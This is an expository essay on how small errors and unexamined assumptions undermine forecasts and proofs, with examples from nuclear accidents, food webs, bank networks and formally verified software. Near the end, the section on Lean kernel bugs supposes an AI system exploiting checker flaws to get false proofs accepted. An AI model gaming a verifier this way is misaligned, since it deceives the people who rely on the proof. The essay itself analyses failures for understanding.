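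The sociologist Charles Perrow studied how failures spread in *Normal Accidents* (1984). His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure in the reactor's cooling system, then stuck open. A control room light indicated that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators assumed that it had closed. They inferred from another instrument that the system contained too much water, so they reduced the emergency cooling while water was escaping through the valve. About half of the reactor's core melted.

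Perrow attributed such accidents to two features, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that operators cannot see or quickly understand. Tight coupling means there is little slack, so one event leads to the next before anyone can intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a problem in one department can wait a few days. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow argued that serious accidents in such systems are inevitable. He called them "normal" for that reason, though he accepted that they are rare.

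Perrow also argued that safety devices can make matters worse by adding interactions. The political scientist Scott Sagan found an example at Thule in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). After the radar station opened, the US Air Force kept a bomber circling nearby so that if the station went silent, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. In January 1968 one of these bombers, carrying four hydrogen bombs, caught fire and crashed on the sea ice about 12 km from the base. If it had hit the station, the crash could have been mistaken for an attack, which is the error the flights were meant to prevent.

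Critics object that Perrow offered no way to measure either feature. He placed industries on a chart by his own judgement, and the sociologist Andrew Hopkins complained that the concepts were too vague to test. Hopkins also doubted that Three Mile Island was unforeseeable. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at a similar plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut the emergency cooling too early. An engineer at the reactors' manufacturer recommended new instructions, but they did not reach the operators in Pennsylvania before the accident. The Ohio incident is a strong objection to calling the Pennsylvania accident inevitable, but it does not show that people could anticipate every such accident.

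Other researchers pointed to complex organisations that run safely. Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts studied American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power company. They found that on a carrier's crowded deck, several people watch for the same problems, authority passes to whoever knows most about an emergency, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing.

These practices are probably worth copying, but a good safety record is weaker evidence than it looks. An organisation with a 1% chance of catastrophe each year has an 82% chance of avoiding one for 20 years. Air traffic control is a better counterexample because it handles so many flights. Perrow answered that its designers had made it simpler and less tightly coupled, partly by keeping different kinds of traffic apart. That may be true, but defenders of the theory could say the same about any complex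 system that turned out to be safe, unless they measured its complexity and coupling beforehand. Designers can still follow some of Perrow's advice without such a measure. For example, keeping aircraft farther apart gives a controller more time to deal with a problem, whatever its cause.

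## How small errors in a model grow in large networks

Predicting the effects of an intervention usually requires knowing how strongly the parts of a system affect one another, and nobody measures those strengths perfectly. In a large network, small measurement errors can combine to make a prediction wrong even about the direction of a change. Keeping aircraft apart doesn't require this kind of prediction, since it protects them even if nobody can calculate what would happen if they came close.

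### A lasting push on three species

Ecologists have studied this problem closely, because managers often want to know what a lasting change to one species, such as a fishing quota or a yearly release of young fish, will do to the others. They call such a change a press perturbation. Suppose that every population in a community is holding steady, and let x list how far each one later moves from that equilibrium. For small movements,

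dx/dt = Ax + p

where p lists the lasting push on each species and A is a table of direct effects. The entry in row i and column j gives the change in species i's growth rate for each extra unit of species j. If the community settles down again, nothing is changing any more, so 0 = Ax + p and

x = −A⁻¹p

A contains only direct effects. Its inverse, A⁻¹, is the table that undoes A, and it combines those effects along every route through the network.

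Take three species, each of which returns to equilibrium at a rate of 1 if left alone. The third species harms the first directly (−0.5), but it also helps the second (0.8), which helps the first (0.6):

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 0.6x₂ − 0.5x₃

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + 0.8x₃

dx₃/dt = −x₃ + 1

The 1 in the last line represents the push. Setting each line to zero gives x₃ = 1, x₂ = 0.8 and x₁ = 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.5 = −0.02, so the predicted effect of a manager releasing more of the third species is a slight fall in the first. But if the true value of the 0.8 is 0.88, a tenth higher, the indirect effect is 0.528 and the first species increases by 0.028, the reverse of the prediction.

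A wrong sign might not matter for such a small change, but *Exact probabilities for the indeterminacy of complex networks* (Koslicki and Novak, 2017) gives an example with a much larger one. Four species form a food chain, except that the top predator also eats the species two steps below it. When the predator's gain from this extra prey is set at 0.045, a lasting boost to the bottom species eventually reduces that species by about 12 units per unit of boost. This happens because the top predator keeps down the middle predator, so the animal that eats the bottom species multiplies. When the gain is set at 0.005, the same boost increases the bottom species by about 0.7 units. A second prediction also changes sign, although the community is stable in both cases.

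Without the extra feeding link, the four species form a simple chain, and no error in the size of a direct effect can reverse any prediction, as long as the effect keeps its sign. Koslicki and Novak found that the predicted sizes are more sensitive to error in this chain than in the web with the extra link, so a forecast can predict the direction of a change reliably but its size poorly.

### Counting the routes

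The three-species example has two routes from the third species to the first. In a row of n species, where each directly affects all those ahead of it and none behind, a route from the last to the first can visit or skip each of the n − 2 species in between. Each choice doubles the number of routes, so there are 2ⁿ⁻² of them, or 256 for ten species and 262,144 for twenty.

Each route contributes the product of the effects along it, and positive and negative contributions partly cancel. An error in the strength of one link affects many of these products. With twenty species, the link between the two neighbours in the middle of the row lies on 65,536 routes, a quarter of the total. Real networks have fewer links than this, but they also have loops, so an effect can pass through the same species several times.

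Inverting the table can magnify errors even when there is only one route. For a single population that returns to equilibrium at rate r, the formula becomes x = p/r. A push of 1 a year shifts the population by 50 if r is 0.02 a year, and by 100 if r is 0.01. The same error of 0.01 would hardly matter if r were 1 a year.

A community of many species has many such rates, called the eigenvalues of A. Each belongs to a pattern in which the populations rise and fall together, and a negative eigenvalue means that the pattern dies away. In *Predicting global community properties from uncertain estimates of interaction strengths* (2015), Barabás and Allesina argue that natural communities probably have some eigenvalues close to zero. They reason that every natural community contains many rare species, which a small disturbance could wipe out, and that a community about to lose a species has an eigenvalue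 near zero. They admit that nobody knows this for certain, but if it is true, measurement will often be too rough. For example, an eigenvalue estimated at −0.01 a year, give or take 0.02, could have an inverse of −33 years or of 100 years.

### Forecasts for food webs

The ecologist Peter Yodzis showed in 1988 that moderate uncertainty about interaction strengths could often reverse the predicted response of a species. In *Predicting community responses to perturbations*, Novak, Wootton and colleagues (2011) asked how large a network has to be before this uncertainty becomes a serious problem. They used networks based on field data and simulated ones that varied in size and connectance, the share of possible links that exist. With only about 25 pairwise interactions, useful predictions already required very accurate estimates of interaction strengths. Even a small community can have that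 many interactions, since eight species form 28 possible pairs.

On average, Novak and colleagues could predict responses with more certainty from poor estimates of how strong each effect was than from knowing only whether it was positive or negative.

Some measurements also improve predictions much more than others. Aufderheide, Rudolf and colleagues (2013), in *How to predict community responses to perturbations*, simulated food webs of 50 species with about 100 feeding links. They gave every number in a web a typical error of 10%, then reduced the error to 2% for one species at a time and checked how closely the predicted pattern of changes matched the true one. Measuring the right 20% of species gave predictions as good as measuring 60–80% chosen at random.

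To find the right 20%, they used the rough model to estimate how strongly each species responds to changes elsewhere and how strongly it affects others. They measured the highest-ranked species, updated the model and ranked the rest again. The species most worth measuring were usually long-lived predators that eat many kinds of prey and are near the top of the food web. The most important numbers for these species were those describing how mortality and predation change with the predator's own abundance.

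This is useful advice about where to spend a research budget, but the test conditions were favorable. The simulated truth and the simulated estimates came from the same equations, every feeding link was known, and a starting error of 10% is small for fieldwork.

Aufderheide and colleagues also tried their method on a real lake. In the 1960s people introduced the peacock bass, a predatory fish, to Gatun Lake in Panama, and ecologists reported in 1973 what had happened to the other species. Using rough estimates based on body size, the model predicted the right direction of change for nine of twelve groups. It wrongly predicted that black terns and a group of small fish would increase and that the blackbelt cichlid, a fish, would decline.

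Someone tossing a coin would get at least nine right about 7% of the time, so the result is better than guessing. But most of the nine were changes an ecologist would expect without a model, such as a decline in the fish the bass eats. The calculation also came forty years after the report, when the outcome was already known.

### Wolves in Yellowstone

A stricter test checks a forecast made before the intervention. Before the US government released wolves in Yellowstone National Park in 1995 and 1996, it published an environmental impact statement that drew on several population models. The statement forecast that about 100 wolves would each kill about 12 large grazing animals a year and would reduce elk numbers by 5–30%. P. J. White and Robert Garrott reviewed such expectations in 2005, a decade after the first release.

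The forecast was right that elk numbers would fall, but each wolf killed closer to 22 animals a year than the predicted 12. The park's northern elk herd fell from about 17,000 in 1995 to about 8,000 in 2004, and by 2013 observers counted fewer than 4,000.

The models may not have underestimated the wolves' effect on the herd. They were meant to forecast the difference that wolves would make, but in the same years hunters outside the park killed many elk, and there was a drought. John Vucetich, Douglas Smith and Daniel Stahler (2005) used elk data from before the wolves arrived to model what would have happened without them. They estimated that the herd would have declined by 7.9% a year from 1995 to 2004, compared with the actual 8.1%. On this estimate, which they said was quite uncertain, the wolves had mostly killed elk that would have died anyway.

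Even ten years of counting elk could not show whether the forecast was right, because observers saw only what happened with wolves. They could estimate what would have happened without wolves only by using a second model, which might also be wrong. Managers can reduce this problem by leaving a comparable area alone, but no area was comparable to Yellowstone.

### When complexity helps

Iles and Novak (2016) later showed, in *Complexity Increases Predictability in Allometrically Constrained Food Webs*, that complexity can make a food web easier to predict. Earlier studies had drawn interaction strengths from the same distribution for every network, but Iles and Novak derived them from body size. In their equations, the energy an animal uses per gram falls with the fourth root of its mass, so an animal 10,000 times heavier than another of the same type uses a tenth as much per gram. Feeding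 rates follow the same pattern.

They generated more than 5,000 food webs that started with 10 to 60 species, let the populations run until they settled, and calculated A for each web. They then added random errors of up to a factor of ten to the interaction strengths, 1,000 times per web, to see how often each predicted direction stayed the same.

Contrary to the earlier studies, webs with more links were more predictable than others of similar size. Larger webs were still less predictable, but predictability fell more slowly with size than in those studies and levelled off. The "complexity" in the paper's title therefore increases predictability only in the sense of more links per species.

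The explanation is that the more complex webs contained many weak interactions and a few very strong ones, so one strong route determined the sign of the net effect and errors on the weak routes hardly mattered. In the three-species example, suppose the third species' effect on the second is estimated at 0.05 instead of 0.8. The net effect on the first is then 0.03 − 0.5 = −0.47. The true effect of the third species on the second would have to be almost 17 times the estimate to reverse the prediction.

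Iles and Novak tested this explanation by keeping a web's links the same while replacing its interaction strengths with values from a more complex web, and predictability increased. This is good evidence that the pattern of strengths was responsible, at least in the simulations. Berlow, Dunne and colleagues had already simulated webs with similar body-size rules in *Simple prediction of interaction strengths in complex food webs*. They found that simple functions of easily observed variables predict well how the loss of one species affects another.

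These findings apply to communities in which eating is the main interaction and body size determines how much each species eats. The rules would not cover, for example, a plant that shades its neighbours or a beaver that floods a valley.

Other kinds of structure can also make responses easier to predict. Giordano and Altafini (2017), in *Qualitative and quantitative responses to press perturbations in ecological networks*, proved that in some networks, including those in which all species benefit one another, the signs of the direct effects determine the signs of all the responses, because effects along different routes cannot cancel out. *Spatial complexity enhances predictability in food webs* reports more predictable responses when species live in a complex network of connected habitats. That study disturbed only one habitat at a time, so it doesn't show what happens when something like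 global warming affects every habitat at once.

### Stability and predictability

Ecologists have argued for longer about a different effect of complexity. In 1972 Robert May asked in "Will a Large Complex System Be Stable?" whether a community with many random interactions would return to equilibrium after a small disturbance. Suppose each of S species returns at a rate of 1 when alone, a share C of the possible interactions exists, and the strengths of those interactions average zero with a standard deviation of σ. When S is large, the eigenvalues fill a disc centred on −1 with a radius of σ√(SC). The community is stable if the whole disc lies to the left of zero, which requires

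σ√(SC) < 1

With σ = 0.4 and C = 0.1, the left side is 0.98 for 60 species and 1.02 for 65. A random community of 60 species would therefore probably be stable, but adding five more would probably make it unstable.

Whether a community recovers from a brief disturbance, which is the subject of May's condition, is a different question from whether someone with imperfect measurements can predict where a lasting push will lead. The three-species community is stable with either value of the uncertain number, because each species returns at a rate of 1 and there are no loops. Yet an error of a tenth in that number reverses the forecast. Conversely, bacteria that double every hour in a fresh dish are not at a stable equilibrium, but their numbers are easy to forecast for the next few hours.

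A community's response to a lasting disturbance becomes harder to predict near the edge of stability, where an eigenvalue approaches zero. The disturbance can shift the populations further, and the same error in the eigenvalue has a larger effect on the predicted shift. A community can therefore satisfy May's stability condition but be too close to the edge for anyone to predict which species will gain from an intervention.

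Barabás and Allesina showed that ecologists can judge a community's stability well while knowing very little about its individual interactions. They assumed that ecologists could measure the strongest positive and negative interactions, knew which interactions were absent, and could sort the rest into strong, medium and weak, with each class about four times weaker than the one above. They applied this scheme to random communities of 50 to 500 species, deliberately misclassifying 10% of the interactions.

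The hardest cases were communities very close to the edge of stability. The crude table was right 90% of the time for communities within 5% of the edge, relative to the total spread of the eigenvalues, and 97% of the time for those within 10%. With only two of the three classes, "strong" and "absent", the method was wrong more often than not for communities near the edge.

Rough estimates are good enough to judge stability because the size of the disc depends on the overall spread of interaction strengths, which many small errors barely change. To predict how one species will respond, an ecologist has to invert the table of interaction strengths, which can greatly magnify the same errors. A rough table might therefore show a manager that a lake will settle down after a new fish arrives, but not whether the perch will survive.

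Barabás and Allesina also tried their method on nine real food webs, but had no data on how each species limits its own growth. All nine came out unstable, which they attributed to the missing data. The comparison therefore shows that a rough table resembles a detailed one, but not that either describes nature correctly.

Even a correct prediction of stability gives little information about the short term. *Reactivity of complex communities can be more important than stability* found that, in many complex communities, some small disturbances grow before they die away. A population could go extinct during that growth, even though the linear model predicts that it would eventually recover.

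### Errors that multiply between banks

May later applied ideas from ecology to finance. With the economist Joseph Stiglitz and others, he co-wrote *The price of complexity in financial networks* (Battiston, Caldarelli and colleagues, 2016). The paper found that small errors about the contracts between banks can lead to large errors in estimates of systemic risk, the chance that the whole system fails.

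In their model, banks lend to one another and also hold outside assets, such as loans to companies. Random shocks change the value of the outside assets. A bank fails if its losses exceed its capital, and its creditors get back only a fraction of what it owed them, called the recovery rate. In slides for a talk on the study, Battiston compares three small networks. In the star, one bank lends to the other two. In the chain, the first lends to the second and the second to the third. In the ring, each bank lends to the next.

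Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if its borrowers repay it and a 40% chance if they fail. A regulator has overestimated the recovery rate, and the 40% should be 50%. If the shocks are independent, the chance that all three banks fail is:

| Network | Banks that lend | Regulator's estimate | Correct figure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 1 | 0.4% | 0.5% | 1.25 |
| Chain | 2 | 1.6% | 2.5% | 1.56 |
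| Ring | 3 | 6.4% | 12.5% | 1.95 |

The regulator made the same mistake in each case, but the mistake enters the calculation once for every bank that lends. In the ring, the true risk is almost twice the estimate. In Battiston's general version, sensitivity to the recovery rate grows with the first, second or third power of the ratio of interbank lending to the risk on the banks' outside assets, depending on the network. The ring has the third power, so it is the most sensitive if the ratio is above 1, which he considers realistic.

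In a ring where each bank would survive if repaid and fail if not, the same contracts and shocks are consistent with every bank surviving or every bank failing. The table's figures for the ring include all such cases as failures. Stiglitz notes in his slides on the study that a network of linked defaults may have several solutions or none. A regulator who knew every contract could therefore still need to know something else, such as what the banks expect of one another, to predict the outcome.

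Regulators often know how much each bank has lent in total but not to whom. Stutzer (2018), in *The Role of Entropy in Estimating Financial Network Default Impact*, argues that a standard way of filling in the unknown debts does not systematically distort estimates of how defaults would redistribute losses. If so, the errors should tend to average out over many cases, but the estimate for a single crisis can still be badly wrong.

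An average can also describe an outcome that rarely happens. Xi, Dou and Dang (2026), in *Systemic Risk in a Multilayer Financial Network*, simulated banks and firms linked by several kinds of credit. The runs clustered around two outcomes, limited contagion and the collapse of the whole system. Near the point where one gives way to the other, a small error in the model of the network could change which outcome a forecaster considers more likely.

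These results are about models, and whole banking systems collapse too rarely for anyone to check the estimated probabilities by counting. Still, the multiplication in the table is hard to avoid. Banks have no known equivalent of the body-size rules that kept most interactions in food webs weak.

### When the equations have the wrong form

So far the equations have had the right form, with errors only in the numbers or in which links exist, but the form can also be wrong. The formula −A⁻¹p assumes that effects are proportional to their causes, and Aufderheide and colleagues warn that it is valid only for reasonably small disturbances. That excludes large ones, such as a predator that sharply reduced most of the fish in a lake.

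Battiston points out that one widely used family of financial models assumes that a default only passes on existing losses. Total losses across banks and their creditors then equal the initial loss, however the banks are connected. The same contracts produce losses at least as large in models where bankruptcy itself destroys value, or where a bank in trouble harms its creditors before it fails. A regulator could not determine which of these models to use by collecting better data on the contracts.

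Godfray and May (2014) note in *Open questions* that species evolve, so the right form for the functions that describe their interactions may also change.

Roman Frigg, Seamus Bradley, Hailiang Du and Leonard Smith argued in "Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices" (2014) that errors of form, which they called structural model error, are worse than chaos. In their example, a forecaster predicts the number of fish in a pond using the same chaotic rule as the insect model, x(next year) = 4 · x(now) · (1 − x(now)), where x is the population as a fraction of the most the pond can hold. The true rule is slightly different. In one version of the example, it gives 0.98f + 0.02f² when the forecaster's rule gives f. From the same starting point, the two rules differ by at most 0.005 after one year.

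Suppose the pond starts at exactly 0.3 and the forecaster knows this. After six years the forecast is 0.32 and the true figure is 0.35. After ten years the forecast is 0.04, which would suggest that the fish have nearly died out, but the true figure is still 0.35.

A forecaster who has the right rule but doesn't know the exact starting point can run the model from many possible starting points and report the results as probabilities. Frigg and colleagues pointed out that this doesn't correct an error in the rule itself, because every run uses the wrong rule, so the probabilities may be wrong too. They concluded that even the slightest such error in a nonlinear model compromises its ability to produce forecasts useful for decisions. Frigg, Smith and David Stainforth used similar reasoning to criticise official British climate projections that gave detailed local probabilities for decades ahead.

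The philosophers William Goodwin and Eric Winsberg replied in "Missing the Forest for the Fish" (2016) that one pond cannot support a general conclusion. The example shows that a small structural error can ruin a forecast, but not that it usually does. Frigg and colleagues had also appealed to mathematical results about structural stability, which concern whether a small change in the equations alters the overall pattern of behaviour. Goodwin and Winsberg objected that these results do not show how quickly forecasts go wrong, or by how much. They added that climate scientists mostly want to know about long-term averages, not the weather on a particular date.

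The critics are right that the damage from a small error depends on the question. In the pond, the two rules give completely different populations for year ten, but under both the long-run average is about half of what the pond can hold. Other small errors also change the long-run behavior. If the 4 in the forecaster's rule should have been 3.83, the population would eventually settle into a regular three-year cycle, and its average would rise to about 0.54 of what the pond can hold. That difference would matter much more to someone planning for the worst year than to someone planning for the average.

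But Frigg and colleagues are right that a forecaster cannot assume a small error in a model's equations is harmless. To show that a particular average is safe from such errors, a forecaster has to examine how it responds to changes in the equations as well as in the numbers put into them. Few forecasters can do this for every equation that might be true.

A bound on the error can sometimes replace that search, as it did for the water tank. If the forecaster knows only that the true figure is never above the rule's figure and at most 0.005 below it, the fish still cannot outgrow the pond, but they might die out in any year when the rule gives less than 0.005.

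## What a proof assumes, and how verified systems have failed

The forecaster in the pond example could not be sure of the rule that governs the fish, but programmers write the rules their programs follow and can prove theorems about the program text. Verified software is therefore one of the most favourable cases for formal models. Researchers have spent years trying to break programs and protocols that others had proved correct, so there is a record of where these systems fail.

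### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. Each stores copies of the same data on several computers, which exchange messages to keep the copies consistent. This is hard to program because computers can crash and networks can lose, repeat or reorder messages. Each system has a protocol, a set of rules for handling these problems, and the developers had proved that they implemented it correctly.

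Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no errors in the protocols, but they found 16 bugs elsewhere. Eleven were in the shim layer, the code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. Two were in specifications and three were in the verification tools.

Most of the shim-layer bugs came from false assumptions about the environment. Chapar's algorithm assumed that the network delivers every message exactly once, but its servers communicated through UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages. When an old update arrived a second time, the server applied it again and could overwrite newer data. Verdi's server assumed that a single network read would return a client's whole request, and it threw an error when only part of one arrived. It also erased the old copy of its data on disk before the new one was safely written, so a crash in between lost both.

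Chapar's developers replied that their guarantee holds whenever communication has the properties they had stated. That is correct, but someone running Chapar over UDP could still read wrong data.

One crash happened in code generated from a verified function. If a Verdi server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function called itself so many times that it ran out of memory. The proof assumed that memory was unlimited, in which case the function would have computed the right answer.

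The worst tool bug was in the program that ran IronFleet's verifier. When the underlying prover crashed, this program misread the output and reported that any code had passed verification, even code that asserted something false. The prover crashed because the developers had packaged it with the wrong libraries.

Fonseca and colleagues also sampled 555 bug reports from four widely used unverified systems. Twelve concerned the protocol, with at least one in each system. The totals aren't comparable, since the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. Still, the absence of protocol errors in the verified systems is good evidence that the proofs worked. A verified component can lack a proved property only if the programmer makes a mistake and a second mistake, in the specification or the verifier, happens to hide it.

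Faria (2017), a safety engineer, commented in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems* that nobody can prove the "entire world", so sooner or later a wrong assumption will come to light. The study by Fonseca and colleagues gives some reason to think that wrong assumptions cluster in certain places outside the proof. All 16 bugs were at the interface between verified and unverified parts, which is typically a few hundred lines of code. Tests aimed at that interface detected 13 of them. But the researchers concentrated on the systems' own code and specifications, so they may have missed errors elsewhere, such as in the operating system.

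### Compilers and random programs

CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. Its developers proved that most of the translation preserves what the source program does. In "Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" (2011), Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr tested it along with ten others. They generated random programs, compiled each with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong.

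The study found more than 325 compiler bugs. Fonseca and colleagues report that 11 of them were in CompCert. Some of these were in the part that first reads the source code, which the proof did not yet cover. Others came from CompCert's description of a processor, which left out a limit on how large a number an instruction could contain. After the developers fixed the early bugs, CompCert was the only compiler in the study for which testing found no wrongly translated program, despite about six years of processor time.

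*Verifying distributed system implementations*, a research proposal by the team behind Verdi, claims that no study has found a test that made CompCert produce wrong code. This overstates the reliability of the early versions, but it is fair for the verified parts.

### A dishonest insider and a reinstalled key

Protocols for secure communication have failed in a similar way. In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a method for two people to confirm each other's identity over a network. Alice sends Bob her name and a secret random number, encrypted so that only Bob can read them. Bob sends the number back with a secret number of his own, encrypted so that only Alice can read them, and she returns his number. By returning the other's number, each shows that they could read a message meant for them. In 1989 Michael Burrows, Martín Abadi and Needham used a formal logic to derive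 the intended conclusions about what each side could believe.

Gavin Lowe showed in 1995 that the protocol fails if one of its users is dishonest. Suppose Alice contacts Ivan, who poses as Alice and passes her message to Bob. Ivan can't read Bob's reply, but he can forward it to Alice, who decrypts the number in it and sends that number back to Ivan, thinking it came from him. Ivan sends it on to Bob, who now believes he is talking to Alice.

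The encryption worked throughout. The 1989 analysis concerned the beliefs of honest users, but Ivan is a legitimate user who misbehaves. Lowe repaired the protocol by adding Bob's name to Bob's reply, so that Alice would notice that it did not come from Ivan. He used a model checker to check a small system running the repaired protocol, then proved that if that system was secure, systems of any size were too.

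Two separate proofs supported the security of WPA2, the standard that most Wi-Fi networks used. Under WPA2, a device and an access point first agree on a fresh key by exchanging four messages, called a handshake. They then encrypt their traffic with that key and a counter, and they must not use the same counter value twice with the same key. Researchers published a proof about the handshake in 2005, and others had analysed the encryption.

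In *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, Vanhoef and Piessens (2017) showed that an attacker could make a device reinstall a key it was already using. This reset the encryption counter, so the device reused old values and some of its traffic became readable. The 2005 proof of the handshake had established that the negotiated key is secret, as Vanhoef (2017) summarises in slides with the same title. The key stayed secret during the attack, so the theorem was still true. However, the proof did not cover reinstalling a key, and the encryption was secure only if reinstallation never reset the counter. This is an example of Rushby's pattern of unanticipated interactions, because the handshake and the encryption had been proved separately but not in combination.

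The first repairs were also inadequate. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020) recount in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* that in 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens bypassed both the fix they had first suggested and the official one. Cremers and colleagues then built the first model detailed enough to reproduce the flaw. They had to include features that seem irrelevant to security, such as a power-saving sleep mode. They also had to relax the usual assumption that encryption is perfect, because that assumption would have hidden the damage from reusing a counter value.

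The researchers proved that, with certain countermeasures added, the keys stay secret and the handshake authenticates both sides. The proof covers a much larger class of attacks than those already known. But the researchers knew which details to include in the model partly because someone had already exploited them.

### Verified cryptography in use

More recent evidence comes from HACL*, a cryptographic library used in part by Firefox and Linux. It contains about 135,000 lines of code generated from verified sources and 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026), a developer's account of the library's first nine years, reports that the team twice found errors in the specifications. Users more commonly found bugs in the connecting code, although it makes up only about 1% of the total.

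People disagree about the record of a newer library, libcrux. Bhargavan wrote in February 2026 that nobody had found a bug in its verified code. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), a preprint last revised in June, lists 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Kobeissi places the other four, which include a wrong constant and a false proof, in verified specification and proof code.

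These claims may be compatible, because a specification can contain a wrong constant while the program contains the right one. But a user who hears that a library is verified would reasonably expect the specification to be right too. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) raises a further problem with the tool that translates the library's source code into the proof language. If the translation changes the code's meaning, the proof is about a different program.

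### Programs that AI agents wrote and proved

AI agents can now write a program and its proof together. Ten of them built lean-zip, a file-compression program, in Lean, a language for both programming and proof. One of lean-zip's main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip. The experimenter removed the theorems and documentation so that the AI agent testing the code would not learn it was verified. The agent then ran 105 million automated tests.

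The tests found no memory errors in the verified code, but they found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs. When a program requested an enormous block of memory, the runtime added a few bytes for bookkeeping, which made the number wrap round to a small one, as a car's mileage counter does after its highest reading. The runtime then reserved far too little space. The tests also crashed the part of lean-zip that opens archives. No theorems had been proved about that part, and it used the size stated in a file without checking it.

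This fits the older record, but it is weaker evidence for the value of the proofs than it appears. Lean is designed to prevent most memory errors even in programs with no theorems, so the language accounts for much of the result.

An audit of the 43 released tasks in *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that build verified software, found 38 defective specifications (the statements to be proved) in nine tasks. Some were false of the reference program, some were impossible for any program to satisfy, and some contradicted one another. In one task, three specifications were supposed to hold for every type of key, but nothing required a key type's comparisons to make sense.

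An audit like this finds specifications that are too strict, but it would miss one that omits a requirement, because a correct program would still satisfy it. IronFleet's specification, for example, did not require the program to recognise repeated requests, although the code did so. When Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers said they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug.

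### Proofs that fool the checker

Lean accepts a theorem only after its kernel, a relatively small program, has checked the proof. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. The disproof exploited a missing check in the kernel. According to the release notes for the repaired version (Lean, 2026), a malicious program could use the fault to get any theorem accepted.

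The usual protection is to check a proof with a second, independently written kernel. In an account skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the developers explain that a week-old version of nanoda, one such checker, also accepted the disproof because of an unrelated bug. A third checker shared Lean's fault because its programmers had copied that part of the design. In its September notes, Lean (2026) reported three more ways to prove a falsehood, all found by an OpenAI researcher using the company's internal models. Nanoda also accepted a false proof based on one of these.

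The Lean project stresses that all three needed deliberately constructed input. They therefore pose little risk to mathematicians checking their own work, but more to anyone checking proofs from an untrusted source, which could include an AI system that tries anything the checker might accept.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a fault outside the kernel. Lean had two versions of a function for extracting part of a text, one for reasoning and one for running programs. Given an extremely distant position, the first returned an empty text and the second returned the whole text. A user could combine the two results to derive a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The "proof" relied on an extra axiom that the compiler is correct. Lean lists a theorem's axioms on request, so a careful reader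 could have noticed the extra one.

### Fetzer's objection and Paulson's reply

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in 1988 that program verification is impossible in principle. A proof is about a mathematical object, but a running program exists in the memory of a physical machine. Fetzer held that proving something about the mathematical object cannot guarantee that it is true of the running program, and he called the belief that it can a category error.

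In 2025 the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson answered Fetzer in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*. He points out that physicists prove theorems about mathematical models of planets and black holes, use the models to make predictions, and check the predictions. Nobody can be certain that the models will hold tomorrow, but people have used them to land on the Moon. Paulson thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who claims that verified software needs no testing.

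People who verify software also test it. Paulson asked a colleague what remained to be tested in seL4, an operating system kernel with a full proof. The colleague's list included code assumed to be correct in the proof, configurations the proof does not cover, timing, and whether the kernel's functions are what its designers intended. Paulson adds that testing alone would be a poor substitute for proof. An experienced driver can predict from a short drive how a car will perform on a steep hill, but Paulson compares software to a car that "might explode if exactly 26 leaves happened to blow underneath it".

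Fetzer was right that deduction alone cannot establish how a physical machine will behave, and Paulson's reply does not dispute this, since physicists also need observations to connect a model to the world. A proof can still give us reason to trust the machine. The verified parts of CompCert and the three distributed systems had far fewer faults than comparable software, which would be unlikely if the proofs had no bearing on how computers behave. Paulson goes slightly too far in saying that the evidence suggests bugs are not discovered in verified code, because Verdi ran out of memory inside a function generated from verified code.

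### The chance that the argument is flawed

How much, then, should a proof reduce someone's estimate of a risk? Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg gave a way to calculate this in "Probing the Improbable" (2010), which they wrote after physicists had argued that the Large Hadron Collider could not cause a global catastrophe. Let X be the accident and let A mean that the safety argument is sound, including its assumptions about the world. Then

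P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

where P(X|A) is the probability of the accident if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is its probability if the argument is flawed.

Suppose a proof puts the risk that a drug pump gives a fatal overdose in a year at 10⁻⁹. There is a 10⁻³ chance that the argument is flawed, and if it is, the risk is 10⁻². Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻² × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

The risk is about 10,000 times the proved figure, and almost all of it comes from the second term. A proof that gave 10⁻¹² instead would barely change the risk.

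Under the formula, a conclusion can be true even if the argument for it is flawed. With these figures, a pump whose proof is wrong still has a 99% chance of going the year without a fatal overdose.

The second term dominated in Castle Bravo, a 1954 hydrogen bomb test. American physicists expected the bomb to release energy equal to about 6 million tonnes of TNT, but it released about 15 million. They had counted on one form of lithium as fuel and treated the other, lithium-7, as almost inert. In the explosion, lithium-7 also produced fuel. A more refined calculation that still left out lithium-7 would not have predicted this. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

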